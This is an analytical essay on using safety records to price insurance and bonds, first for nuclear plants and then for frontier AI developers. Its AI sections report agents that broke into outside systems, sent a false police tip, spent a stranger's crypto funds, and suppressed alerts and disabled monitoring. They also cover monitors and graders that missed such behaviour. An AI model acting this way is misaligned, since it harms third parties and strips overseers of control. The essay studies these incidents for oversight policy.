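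This price is based on a site's record of leading indicators and compliance instead of past disasters. ANI does not appear to publish the size of the credits and charges, but they cannot be very large in dollars, because the average premium for a site with one reactor was about $1.1 million in 2025. At that price, ANI's members would break even on claims if a site used up its whole $500 million policy about once every 450 years.

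A 20% charge for poor performance would cost this site $220,000 a year. A typical American reactor produces about 1,000 megawatts, so if its electricity sells for $40 a megawatt-hour, it earns $960,000 a day. The charge equals five and a half hours of revenue. An owner that ignores the cost of a breakdown is unlikely to change its behavior because of a charge that small.

Other parts of ANI's pricing do even less to reward an individual plant for safety. ANI can refund up to 75% of premiums, but refunds depend on claims across the industry, so one plant's claims also reduce the refunds of careful plants. Insurance against claims by workers cost a flat $67,000 per reactor in 2019. The charge for administering the second layer and covering possible defaults was a flat $30,000.

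An insurer may have more influence by deciding whether to offer cover at all, especially for new designs with no operating history. WTW's *Evaluating risk for advanced nuclear* (2026), an interview with an ANI engineering director, introduces the insurer's engineering review as something that "quietly determines whether projects move forward". WTW, an insurance broker, has a commercial reason to say so, but a reactor that is required to have insurance cannot operate without it.

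NEIL is in a similar position because it is the only company that sells the property insurance the NRC requires. It employs its own engineers to help members prevent losses, and in 2019 it also took on 27% of the risk under ANI's public liability policies. NEIL reportedly considers INPO's confidential plant ratings when it sets premiums. It does not appear to have disclosed how it uses them or how much a better rating saves an owner, so outsiders cannot tell whether the ratings change conduct by affecting premiums or by embarrassing owners in front of other owners.

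American plants have improved. The Nuclear Energy Institute's *The Nexus Between Safety and Operational Performance in the US Nuclear Industry* claims that every INPO and NRC indicator got better over 20 years, and that risk fell by a factor of three to seven. The institute represents the industry, and its figures do not isolate the effect of insurance. Owners also had other reasons to improve, because they had to follow new safety rules and earned more from reactors that ran without interruption. The number of operating reactors fell from 110 in 1996 to 94 in 2020, and average performance would have risen if the worst performers were more likely to close. When Michigan switched to private tank insurance, Illinois could serve as a comparison, but all large American reactors have the same liability insurer and the same property insurer, so there is no similar comparison among them.

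### Money for dismantling the plant

A nuclear plant's owner usually builds up a decommissioning fund while the plant is running, and federal rules base the minimum amount on the reactor's type and size. An excellent safety record does not make the reactor much cheaper to take apart.

Safety can still affect whether there is enough money for decommissioning. Suppose decommissioning will cost $800 million and the owner saves $20 million a year for 40 years, ignoring investment returns. If an accident closes the plant after 15 years, the fund has only $300 million. The property insurance would help pay for decontamination, but the owner would still be $500 million short for the decommissioning it had planned. A regulator can reduce this risk by making owners fill the fund early, as Alberta's government has proposed for new wells.

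A plant's safety record would matter more if an insurer promised to cover a shortfall in decommissioning funds. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2004) was reviewing the first two proposals to use insurance for decommissioning, one from the broker Marsh and one from NEIL. Under such a policy, the insurer might lose money if a badly run plant closed early, so it would have a reason to examine how the owner ran it.

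### Whether the cap is a subsidy

Critics of the Price-Anderson Act argue that it subsidizes nuclear power, because the public bears the cost of any damage above the $16.3 billion cap and the owners pay nothing for this protection. An accident as expensive as Fukushima would leave more than 90% of the damage uncovered.

The value of the subsidy depends on a probability that nobody can measure well. Suppose one in ten core-damage accidents were as bad as Fukushima. At the core-damage rate implied by the NRC's report, each reactor would have a 1 in 180,000 chance of such an accident each year. The expected damage above the cap would be about $1 million a year, close to what a one-reactor site already pays for primary insurance. If the true chance were ten times higher, the subsidy would be worth about $10 million a year per reactor. An insurer would also want to be paid well for accepting a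 risk that could bankrupt it.

Arceneaux and colleagues claim that the act has achieved its aims at "a negligible cost to the public", because the federal government has not had to indemnify large operating reactors since 1982. But this counts only what the government has spent and leaves out the risk the public bears even if no accident happens. ANI also supplied much of their report's discussion of insurance, and it has an obvious interest in keeping the system.

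A better defense of the cap is that abolishing it would not produce the missing money. A utility with $30 billion in assets could not pay for $200 billion of damage, and the victims might spend years in bankruptcy court. The American system at least makes $16 billion available and does not require victims of a severe accident to prove fault. In 2020 its total exceeded the private funds available in the next ten countries combined.

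This addresses the complaint about compensation better than the one about incentives. Suppose the utility owns four reactors and one has a $200 billion accident. The table leaves out the loss of the reactor itself and any damage to the company's business.

| Rule | What the utility owes after its primary insurance pays | What it can lose |
|---|---|---|
| No cap and no sharing | $199.5 billion | All $30 billion of its assets |
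| $16.3 billion cap, no sharing | $15.8 billion | $15.8 billion |
| Equal sharing, no cap | $8.4 billion | $8.4 billion |
| Equal sharing and the cap | $0.66 billion | $0.66 billion |

The cap and the equal sharing both weaken the threat of liability, so the critics are right about the incentive, but they should object to the equal shares as well as the cap. Defenders can reply that the owner would still lose a valuable reactor in an accident, and that the NRC can order the reactor to shut down long before one happens. Those threats do not depend on the act and are probably stronger than a small yearly chance of paying more.

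Congress could make the shares unequal. Suppose a badly rated reactor had to contribute $300 million after an accident, while a well-rated one contributed $100 million. If the yearly chance of an accident large enough to require the full contribution were 1 in 1,000, the bad rating would add only $200,000 a year to the owner's expected costs. A larger annual premium for poorly run plants would be a more noticeable incentive, and they would pay it whether or not there was an accident.

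### Confidential ratings and public accountability

INPO does not publish its ratings of individual plants. Plant staff may admit more to visiting colleagues if their answers will not appear in a newspaper or a lawsuit. An inspector from another utility may also be franker in private, since publicly condemning one plant could damage the whole industry. The Deepwater Horizon survey suggests workers will disclose uncomfortable things under the right conditions, though its results did not prevent the explosion.

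The people living near a plant bear some of the risk, however, and they cannot see whether its peers consider it dangerous or check whether INPO is too lenient. The oil industry had a similar problem with the American Petroleum Institute, which wrote safety standards and also lobbied for oil companies. An industry representative told the oil spill commission that the institute's proposed standards had come to reflect the "lowest common denominator". The nuclear industry at least divides these jobs between INPO, which inspects plants, and the Nuclear Energy Institute, which lobbies.

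Attaching money to a confidential rating could make people less candid. A plant manager who knows that admitting a problem will raise the premium is tempted to hide it, just as an employer may be tempted to hide an injury. The temptation may be small if the charge is a few hundred thousand dollars a year and the plant earns that much in hours. But a charge large enough to change how the owner runs the plant would probably also change what its staff tell the inspectors.

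The United States partly avoids this choice by having two systems. INPO can hold frank discussions in private while the NRC sends its own inspectors and publishes its own indicators. This is much better than relying on either alone. But if a plant has good public indicators and a poor INPO rating, the public has no way of knowing about the rating.

The ratings could go to regulators and insurers without being made public. When the oil spill commission considered an INPO-style body for drilling in 2010, one possibility was for that body to give its evaluations to both, according to Insurance Journal's *Commission Weighs Self-Governing Body for Oil Drilling Safety* (2010). INPO could also publish each plant's overall rating after, say, five years, while keeping the interviews private. Researchers could then test whether poorly rated plants went on to have more safety-system failures, and whether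 their insurers had charged them more. Some managers would be less open if they expected the ratings to be published eventually, but five years would give them time to fix the problem first.

A regulator that uses a safety rating to demand more financial security should show the operator the findings behind the rating, even if it withholds the names of employees who spoke to inspectors. It should also confirm the most serious findings through its own inspection, so that it can defend the demand in court without exposing those employees.

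## Frontier AI developers: what a safety record would consist of

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Like a nuclear plant, it could be dangerous for years without having a disaster, so an insurer or regulator would have to rate it on warning signs that occur more often than disasters. Some occurred in 2026, when agents from four developers reached computer systems that nobody had authorized them to use. (An agent is software that uses an AI model and other tools to carry out tasks with little human direction.) But the evidence comes mostly from the developers.

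### The incidents of 2026

The table gives the main cases, drawn from the Associated Press' *A Timeline of Developments in AI Safety* (2026) and, for the October 15 disclosure, from Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA vulneraron sitios y gastaron fondos* (2026).

| Developer | What its agents did | When | Who made it public |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Broke into Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | July | OpenAI, July 21, a week after Hugging Face detected the intrusion |
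| Anthropic | Broke into three organizations | Earlier in the year | Anthropic, July 30 |
| Meta | Broke into another company | Earlier in the year | Meta, August 5 |
| Google | Broke into three companies | May | Google, September 18, after the Wall Street Journal asked |
| OpenAI | Got into an Australian government site for health statistics | June 18 | Australia's prime minister, September 24 |
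| Anthropic | Sent a false tip to a police website about an unsolved murder | July 18 | Anthropic, October 9 |
| OpenAI | Took non-public data from outside systems and spent funds from a stranger's cryptocurrency wallet | June | OpenAI, October 15 |

The attack on Hugging Face was by far the largest. About 700 agents took part over two and a half days, according to California's November 16 lawsuit against OpenAI. Most of the other cases did little known damage. The police site marked the false tip as spam, and the Australian government said no personal information had been accessed.

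Anthropic contacted the three organizations and later changed its training to make false tips less likely. OpenAI tightened its agents' internet access and added monitoring. In September it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because of unauthorized behavior.

Several of these cases share a contractor. A startup called Irregular was running the tests in which Google's and Meta's models broke into other companies. It traced Meta's case to a test-environment problem that Anthropic had disclosed a week earlier. A rating that counted incidents by developer would treat these as separate failures, although they may have had a common cause. It would still be reasonable to hold the developers responsible, because they chose the contractor and could have checked its work. But an insurer covering all three could face claims from each of them over one contractor's mistake.

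### Disclosed incidents

The simplest record is a count of the incidents each developer has disclosed. The developer produces the count, outsiders can rarely verify it, and it is a poor way to compare companies.

Incident counts differ by source even for OpenAI alone. Its public page listed 19 in mid-October, according to Financiarul's *OpenAI raportează patru incidente cu agenți AI*. Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026) reports that the public total was 27 a month later, but that OpenAI had told California's investigators it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That would mean it had published about a third of them. Jordan Mills (2026), in *California Sues OpenAI Over 81 Hidden AI Agent Incidents*, treats at least 80 as undisclosed, which is hard to reconcile with the 27 published. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public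 Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the 80 are the company's own reports, not separately confirmed cyberattacks.

A looser definition gives a far larger number. In September, Madison Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop* that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents.

It is also unclear what counts as one incident. The Hugging Face attack involved hundreds of agents but appears in most lists as a single event. In September OpenAI published six reports of unexpected behavior, one of which covered 27 instances of a model editing the summaries it used to continue its work, according to ITPro's *OpenAI reveals six more rogue AI incidents*. Someone could reasonably count those instances as one incident or as 27.

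OpenAI had no settled rule for deciding which cases to disclose. When its agents wrote to several outside websites without permission, the company treated this as a research finding about how its models behave and did not disclose it promptly. It treated the Hugging Face attack as a security breach and announced it the next day. In a statement published in Engadget's *OpenAI responds after report exposed another incident*, the company conceded that it was "past time" to define standards for sharing such incidents.

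The count also rises when a developer searches harder for incidents, so a developer that never searched would have a cleaner record than one that did. Anthropic found its three break-ins by reviewing more than 141,000 test runs. OpenAI found two of its June incidents on August 13 by rerunning its monitoring over old logs.

### Findings by regulators

A regulator's finding would be better evidence because the regulator can demand documents and the developer can contest the result. Hardly any such findings exist yet, and allegations and demands for information do not count as findings. The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI ignored warning signs, misled the public about its safeguards and obstructed the state's investigation, but no court has ruled on these allegations. The Iowa Attorney General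 and a coalition of other states have also demanded more information from OpenAI.

A lawsuit is also weak evidence of how one developer compares with the rest. OpenAI's spokesperson complained that California was singling out his company for a problem that all the major developers have found, according to KPBS's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). His objection is reasonable for ratings, because if California investigates only one company, only that company can acquire a bad regulatory record there. Oil companies in New Mexico could likewise look cleaner just because the EPA checked them less often.

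The size of a penalty may not be a useful measure of severity. California is seeking $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If a court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by each entity, the penalties would total $400,000, which is trivial for a company of this size. California also wants court orders that could change how OpenAI tests its models. Those orders would matter more to the company and be more informative to an insurer.

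### Outside audits and evaluations

Outside evaluators' results are the easiest to compare because they can run the same test on several companies' models under the same conditions. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, found that agents took unauthorized action on the live internet in 10 of 122 test runs, according to *AI Agents Security Breach Hit 10 Orgs in 2026* (Cross, 2026). That is about 8%, but with so few runs the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 4% to 14%.

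A test result mostly describes the model. An insurer learns less from it about whether the developer isolates its test systems, reads its logs or fixes problems. An auditor would have to examine those practices inside the company. On the day California sued, OpenAI announced that four independent evaluators would monitor its systems during testing before release, as Jordan Mills reports. The evaluators' value will depend on whether they can choose what to examine and publish what they find. An evaluator that relies on the developer for access and fees has some reason to judge it leniently.

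Outsiders can also find incidents without the developer's help. Transluce, a research lab that evaluates AI systems, found an unsuccessful attempt, apparently by OpenAI's agents, to hack a US Education Department website. It later found similar attempts on a Canadian government site but could not confidently attribute them to OpenAI. Such evidence is independent, but it covers only agents that leave traces where someone happens to look.

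*Documented AI Agent Incidents*, an outside evaluator's catalogue, can be sorted by model and by source. It includes 25 cases in which an agent both overstepped its instructions and deceived someone. None of the catalogue's cases involved an agent effectively disabling monitors or erasing evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught them all. That is encouraging for using logs as a safety record, but it may not remain true. In early October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026).

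### Keeping its own promises

Large developers publish safety frameworks that explain how they will test for severe risks and respond to any they find. A regulator could check whether each developer follows its own framework. This suits a new industry because nobody has to agree on the best precautions first.

The developer writes the framework and usually reports on its own compliance. Outsiders have trouble verifying those reports because many of the framework's promises concern internal tests and decisions. California alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies", and OpenAI has admitted that it did not monitor its agents in ways its researchers considered important. However, internal policies can be stricter than a published framework, so a developer that breaks an internal policy has not necessarily broken its framework.

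Comparing developers this way is difficult mainly because their promises differ. Suppose one developer promises to review every agent's log within 24 hours and does so 97% of the time, while another promises to review logs "as appropriate" and reviews 20% of them. Only the first has broken its framework. If broken promises raised the price of insurance, both would learn to promise less. A regulator could prevent this by setting a minimum that every framework must contain and rating developers against it. The regulator could still require developers to keep their stricter promises without charging them more for having made them.

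### Speed and candor

How a developer responds to an incident may be the most useful evidence available now. Much of that evidence is dates, which outsiders can partly check against the records of those affected.

There are two delays to measure: the time from incident to discovery, which depends on monitoring, and the time from discovery to disclosure, which depends on candor and on how complicated the investigation is. OpenAI discovered two June incidents on August 13, about two months after they occurred, and published them 63 days later. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, notes that the company had rated two of the cases it published that week as critical. Combining the two delays into a single figure of four months would hide that OpenAI had to improve both its monitoring and its disclosure.

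In September, OpenAI set targets for disclosing misalignment incidents in *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*. Any employee can report a possible incident for review. The company aims to publish straightforward cases within six business days and those needing a minor investigation within 12, according to Gulf News' *OpenAI unveils system to track and disclose AI misalignment incidents*. It set no deadline for complex cases, which are likely to include the most serious ones. OpenAI also decides how to categorize each case and whether to publish it.

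A fairer test would require the developer to send a short notice to the regulator and anyone affected within a few days, and a full report later. The developer could then investigate thoroughly without delaying the warning to victims. Australia's prime minister complained that OpenAI had taken too long to reveal the break-in there, and a government that learns of an intrusion after three months has lost time it could have spent checking its systems.

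Companies could be compared on these delays if they all recorded the same dates, but at present they do not. Google's break-ins took place in May and became public in September, but outsiders cannot tell when Google learned of them. The Indian Express' *OpenAI discloses new AI misalignment incidents* reports that Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, like OpenAI, disclosed incidents months late.

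It is harder to score how candidly a developer responds than how quickly. California says that OpenAI answered its subpoenas with little more than public information, blog posts and redacted messages, while OpenAI says it has engaged constructively. Until a court or regulator settles such a dispute, an insurer would do better to rely on the dates of the responses.

### What the law now supplies

Several governments have begun to require parts of this record.

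| Law or agreement | Starts | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | January 2026 | Incident reports to the state within 15 days, and penalties for large developers that break their own published frameworks |
| EU AI Act | European Commission can enforce the rules on general-purpose models from August 2026 | Reports of serious incidents, and powers to demand documents, evaluate models and impose fines |
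| White House accord | September 2026 | A voluntary commitment to internal controls and outside auditors |
| New York's RAISE Act | January 2027 | Incident reports within 72 hours |
| Illinois law | 2028 | Independent audits |

The Illinois audits could be the most useful of these for setting premiums, if auditors apply a common standard and insurers can see the results. The New York law also creates an oversight office in the state's Department of Financial Services, which already regulates insurers and so may be better placed than most to judge whether an AI safety record could be used to set premiums. The White House accord is much weaker evidence because, as KPBS notes, it is not binding.

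The California reports are of limited help. The state need only publish anonymized totals, which would not let an insurer compare two developers. The law also defines a reportable "critical safety incident" narrowly. The definition covers loss of control of a model, or tampering with or theft of its weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), if this causes death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage. A model deceiving its developer to escape its controls counts only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke such behavior and materially increases catastrophic risk.

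None of the 2026 break-ins is known to have injured anyone, so most of them may not have been reportable under that law. California's suit relies on much older rules about unfair competition and public nuisance. The EU's broader definition of a serious incident includes serious harm to property and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights, but it is still uncertain how severe an intrusion must be to qualify.

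A definition of an incident used to rate developers should cover cases in which no one was injured, because the purpose is to learn something before anyone gets hurt. It could include every case in which an agent used an outside system without permission or disabled a safeguard. Regulators could grade the cases by severity, as offshore inspectors do. When many agents fail for the same reason, the report should give one cause and the number of agents affected.

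### No common measure of exposure

A count of AI incidents, like a count of offshore violations, means little without a measure of activity to divide it by. The offshore regulator can use the number of inspections or components, but AI has no agreed equivalent.

The published figures show how much the choice matters. Anthropic found three break-ins in about 141,000 runs, or one in 47,000. The UK AI Security Institute's rate was 10 in 122, nearly 4,000 times as high. The tests differed, the agents may have had different access to the internet, and the institute may have counted milder actions, so the gap does not mean that one set of models was thousands of times more dangerous.

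Dividing by the number of runs also treats a task that takes a minute the same as one that takes a week. A better denominator would be the number of hours agents spend working with some possible route to outside systems, including routes the developer believes it has blocked. Developers could calculate this from their logs and report training, testing and internal use separately, and an auditor could check the totals.

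The count would still depend on how well each developer searches its logs. An auditor could estimate this by planting known examples of misbehavior in them and seeing how many the developer's monitors catch. Suppose two invented developers, Cedar and Elm, each search a random sample of their logs.

| | Cedar | Elm |
|---|---|---|
| Hours of agent work | 3 million | 3 million |
| Incidents found | 12 | 6 |
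| Share of logs searched | 50% | 10% |
| Share of planted cases caught | 80% | 50% |
| Estimated incidents in all logs | 12 ÷ (0.5 × 0.8) = 30 | 6 ÷ (0.1 × 0.5) = 120 |
| Estimated incidents per million hours | 10 | 40 |

Elm has reported half as many incidents as Cedar but has probably had four times as many. These estimates are rough. If incidents happen at random, Cedar's true total could plausibly be between 16 and 52, and Elm's between 44 and 261. The estimates would also be too low if real misbehavior is harder to spot than planted misbehavior. In one of OpenAI's June cases, an AI model that graded the agent's answers did not consistently flag the agent's unauthorized behavior, according to Financiarul. The adjusted figures are still much fairer than the raw counts, and they give Elm no advantage from searching less.

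### A record that belongs to an older model

An oil platform changes slowly, so last year's inspections are a reasonable guide to this year's risk, but an AI developer may replace its best model within months. The new model may behave better. Anthropic, for example, says its newer models are less likely to take "destructive actions". But a new model may also be able to do harm that the old one could not. GPT-6.1 Astra completed more tasks than its predecessor, but OpenAI delayed it over unauthorized behavior. In its complaint, California describes the models that OpenAI is developing as far more advanced than anything on the market.

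It would be best to keep two records, one for the developer and one for each model. The developer's practices caused much of what went wrong in the 2026 incidents, including how it isolated its tests, whether it read its logs and how quickly it told people. Those practices probably persist from one model to the next, so several years of evidence about them would be useful. Evidence about a model's own behavior should count for much less once the developer replaces that model. In the formula that insurers use for workplace injuries, the amount of experience in the model record would restart near zero.

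Tests before release can fill some of the gap. If a new model completes 1,000 realistic test runs without an unauthorized action, an evaluator can be 95% confident that the true rate of such actions is below about 0.3% of runs. But at 0.3%, a developer that ran a million such tasks a year would have 3,000 incidents. Ruling out rare failures takes many more runs, and extra runs will not reveal a danger that the test does not cover. Even a developer with an excellent safety record should therefore have to test each important new model, and a large jump in capability should raise the financial security required until there is some experience with the model.

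Even the company's practices can become inadequate. According to the Associated Press, California's complaint cites research published by OpenAI in November that found models become harder to supervise as they become more capable. The same monitoring might therefore deserve a good rating in 2026 and a poor one in 2027.

### When disclosure costs money

Developers disclose most incidents themselves, so charging them for each one would give them a reason not to report. Employers face the same temptation when a claim raises their workers' compensation premium, but a developer may find it easier to hide an incident because, unlike an injured worker, a company whose database an agent has copied may not know it was harmed.

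OpenAI's experience could discourage other developers from publishing safety information. It has published detailed reports and set up a disclosure process, and California used the company's disclosures in suing it. The state would answer that it is suing over unsafe testing and misleading statements, and that OpenAI published too little. That may be true, but competitors deciding whether to publish their own logs will still take the lawsuit into account.

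A regulator can make reporting an incident cheaper than hiding it by charging nothing extra for a minor incident that the developer finds, reports promptly and fixes, and charging heavily for one that it hides. If few hidden incidents are discovered, the penalty has to be several times what the developer saves by hiding one, as with injuries that employers hide. A small employer might be unable to pay that much, but a large AI developer could, so the threat is more credible for AI developers.

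If incidents were more likely to be discovered, a smaller penalty would be sufficient. Outside researchers, journalists and affected governments all exposed incidents in 2026, and employees could expose more if the law protected them. Auditors could inspect a random selection of logs instead of only those the developer provides.

The price of financial assurance should depend mainly on measures that a developer cannot improve by hiding incidents, such as the share of logs it searches, how many planted cases its monitors catch, how well it isolates its tests and how its models perform in outside evaluations. A serious incident could still raise the price if it showed that one of those protections had failed. Hiding the incident would gain the developer little, because the auditor would probably find the weak protection anyway.

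## Frontier AI developers: proposals for insurance and bonds

A safety record can affect an AI developer's insurance premiums only if the developer is insured. No law appears to require frontier AI developers to buy insurance or post security. The main U.S. federal bill, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would make large developers publish safety frameworks and hire an independent auditor every year. Gabriel Weil, a law professor who favors compulsory insurance, writes that linking such insurance to the bill would take an amendment (*Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees*, 2026).

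A liability policy pays only what its holder legally owes, so requiring developers to insure achieves little if they have little liability. Weil and Arnold (2025) made this point in comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*. Some proposals would increase developers' liability, and others would reduce it. *Holding AI Companies Accountable for Catastrophic Harm* (2026), from the advocacy group Future of Life Institute, summarizes a model bill that would make developers strictly liable for catastrophes, including events that kill at least 100 people or do $1 billion of property damage. The summary lists no duty to insure, so a developer might still owe more than it could pay.

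The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February, would instead protect developers from liability for critical harms they did not cause intentionally or recklessly, provided they had published a safety protocol and a transparency report. OpenAI supported the bill, according to Tech Newsday's *OpenAI supports state bill limiting liability for catastrophic AI harm* (2026). The European Commission has withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

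### What insurers cover now

Developers carry ordinary business insurance. Trout (2025) reports in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* that brokers expect existing policies to pay for most of the harm AI has done so far, such as false answers and copyright violations. Few of those policies mention AI. Insurers call this unstated coverage silent cover, and some are now writing exclusions to end it.

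Other insurers sell policies that explicitly cover AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI models since 2018, and underwriters at Lloyd's back policies for losses from chatbot errors, according to Weil. But Trout (2026), in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance*, says that OpenAI and Anthropic already cannot buy enough cover for the multibillion-dollar lawsuits they face.

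Insurance for catastrophes is even scarcer. Existing policies almost certainly exclude acts of war, nuclear harm and the failure of critical infrastructure. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects a few of them to offer AI developers a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover. He expects the annual premium to be 6% to 10% of the policy limit, compared with typical rates of 0.05% to 0.5% for ordinary cyber insurance. He expects the market to fail for cover much above $500 million.

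Abraham and Sharkey (2026) think worries about insurability are exaggerated. In *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, they note that cyber insurance also began with tiny policies and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* is more pessimistic, citing a Geneva Association assessment that generative AI fails three of nine standard tests of insurability and strains five more, mainly because insurers cannot see which models their clients run or whether the promised controls exist.

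Abraham and Sharkey may well be right about everyday losses. For catastrophes, cyber insurance is a less encouraging precedent, because most cyber policies still have low limits or exclude catastrophic losses.

### Insurers as supervisors

Under Weil's proposal, the government would set a minimum amount of cover and check that insurers were solvent, and insurers would judge whether developers were safe. An insurer would lose money on claims if it underestimated the danger and lose the client if it overestimated it. Insurers could hire the same outside evaluators a regulator would use, keep monitoring the developer after selling the policy, and make cover conditional on fixing problems.

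He takes the idea from the history of electrical safety. Fire insurers had to pay when badly wired buildings burned, so in 1894 they backed the laboratory that became Underwriters Laboratories. As its customers, they had a financial interest in accurate test results.

Under this scheme, a developer's safety record would affect its premium. Weil would base premiums on a model's training compute, its test results and how widely the developer deploys it, with an extra charge where the risk is hard to judge. A developer that searched few of its logs would therefore pay more, even if it had reported few incidents. Each policy would cover the whole company for one year. A new frontier training run or a decision to publish a model's weights would trigger a reassessment by the insurer.

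Weil accepts that this does not work for extreme catastrophes. If a loss would bankrupt both the developer and the insurer, the insurer has no more reason than a paid auditor to worry about the part it could not pay. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and leave the most extreme risks to public oversight.

### When insurance makes an industry safer

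Cristian Trout has worked out in more detail when such a requirement would help. He now works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up that helps insurers price AI risk, but he did the research before joining and without its funding.

Trout first looks for reasons why companies take too little care without insurance, since insurers can improve safety only if there is a shortfall to correct. He then asks whether insurers would have the means and motive to correct it, and whether the improvement would outweigh the moral hazard that insurance creates.

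AI companies may take too little care because they are judgment-proof, meaning that they could not pay the damages they would owe. Trout tests this by considering whether they could pay a sudden liability of $20 billion, roughly the most that any company can insure. In mid-2025 Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon each had net assets in the hundreds of billions of dollars, so he finds it extremely unlikely that they would be unable to pay. Smaller start-ups such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly could not pay. OpenAI and Anthropic lacked the spare cash but might have raised it from investors, unless the disaster scared the investors away. Both companies have grown a great deal since then.

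Trout's test reflects the insurance market more than AI, because he chose $20 billion as the limit of what insurers can cover. A company with $300 billion could easily pay $20 billion but would be judgment-proof against a $500 billion loss. His conclusion that other problems matter more than a shortage of assets holds for disasters that insurers could mostly pay for.

Developers are racing for a market that may have few winners. Each pays the full cost of its own safety research while competitors share the benefit. A disaster at one developer would damage the reputation of all of them, as the Three Mile Island accident damaged the reputation of the nuclear power industry. Young companies with optimistic founders also tend to neglect rare dangers.

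An insurer that covers the whole industry could have a reason to fund some research that no single developer would. Suppose a research program costs $100 million and would reduce the expected liability of each of five developers by $30 million. No developer would pay for it alone, but an insurer covering all five would save $150 million in expected claims, which is $50 million more than the program costs.

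Whether insurers do such things depends on how the insurance requirement is designed. Trout expects little from a broad requirement for many companies to each hold about $100 million of cover that excludes catastrophes. Insurers would compete for business and wait to learn the risk from claims. Large companies such as Google and Microsoft would use a captive, an insurance subsidiary that covers only its parent, and so would still supervise themselves.

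He would instead require only the few most advanced developers to carry insurance against named catastrophes, with limits of perhaps $2 billion or more. They could not use captives, which are insurers owned by the companies they cover. Since ordinary insurers would probably refuse to cover these developers, the government would encourage them to form a mutual, an insurer owned by its policyholders. If the developers did not form one, the government would threaten to make insurance companies cover them through a joint pool. The nuclear industry has both a mutual and a pool.

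Trout supports this with an example from nuclear power. By the 1970s, insurers estimated that serious reactor incidents occurred about once in 400 reactor-years, which proved to be the right order of magnitude. The latest government report at the time had estimated once in 20,000. This is good evidence that insurers can price a rare risk for an industry as a whole, but it does not show that they could tell a safe reactor from a dangerous one, which a record-based premium requires.

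### The warning from cyber insurance

Daniel Schwarcz, who studies insurance law, and Josephine Wolff, who studies cybersecurity policy, doubt that insurers would make AI safer. In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (2025), they note that the US government had similar hopes for cyber insurance. In 2012 the Department of Homeland Security convened experts to help that market grow, expecting insurers to discover which precautions worked and reward clients who took them.

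The cyber insurance market grew, but insurers never got good data. Companies did not have to report most attacks, and attackers changed their methods, so past claims were a poor guide to future ones. A surge of ransomware in 2019 and 2020 surprised insurers, and many clients' premiums doubled or tripled.

Insurers also struggled to judge individual clients. Most relied on long questionnaires, which cover whether a company uses multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) but can miss old accounts without it. They usually set premiums by revenue and industry, so a company that spent heavily on security paid about the same as a similar one that did not. Schwarcz and Wolff expect the same to happen with AI insurance.

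*The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) explains that an insurer that insists on thorough assessments may lose customers to a competitor, because clients and brokers press for quick, undemanding ones. Insurers can also reduce their losses without making anyone safer. For example, after a cyberattack, the lawyers they supply sometimes keep the findings out of writing so that nobody can use them in court, which leaves the next insurer knowing less about what went wrong.

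Trout replies that cyber insurers have improved, and that they now scan clients' systems continuously and broadly agree on some controls to require. Insurers could similarly test AI systems themselves, far more cheaply than anyone could test a nuclear plant to destruction. A mutual or a compulsory pool would have leverage because no competitor would be offering easier terms. Strict liability would leave less to litigate, which would make prevention a better investment.

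He also argues that crude premiums would still help, because a price that rises with the scale of a developer's operations gives the developer a reason to expand less recklessly, even if the insurer cannot measure its care. This is a sensible defense of insurance, but such premiums would not reflect the developer's safety record. Two developers of the same size would pay the same premium, however differently they ran their tests.

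Schwarcz and Wolff's best answer is that Trout's remedies first need the government to require insurance, clarify liability and make companies report incidents. They would rather the government put that effort into requiring audits and tests directly. They concede that regulators would face many of the same difficulties, which weakens the case for relying on regulators alone.

Both sides support mandatory reporting, and the incident and audit laws now taking effect may supply some of the data that cyber insurers lacked. Until insurers have that data, they could use a developer's safety record more reliably to set conditions for coverage than to set prices. For example, an insurer can refuse to cover a developer that does not monitor its logs without knowing how much monitoring reduces the chance of a catastrophe.

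### Catastrophe bonds

Investors could provide some of the money that insurers will not. The essay *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable* (Reti and Weil, 2026) proposes catastrophe bonds for AI, modeled on those that already cover hurricanes and earthquakes. According to his AI Frontiers profile, Reti runs a start-up that quantifies AI risk, which gives him a commercial interest in the idea.

Suppose a developer wants $100 million of cover. It sets up a separate company, which sells $100 million of bonds to investors and keeps the money in safe assets as collateral. The developer pays the investors a yearly coupon, which works like an insurance premium. If a defined catastrophe occurs, the collateral helps pay for the damage and the investors lose it. Otherwise they get their money back when the bond ends. Because the money is set aside from the start, victims do not depend on an insurer staying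 solvent.

Reti and Weil assume that investors would expect to lose 2% of the collateral a year and would want four to six times that on top, because the risk is so uncertain. The coupon would be

2% + (4 to 6) × 2% = 10% to 14%

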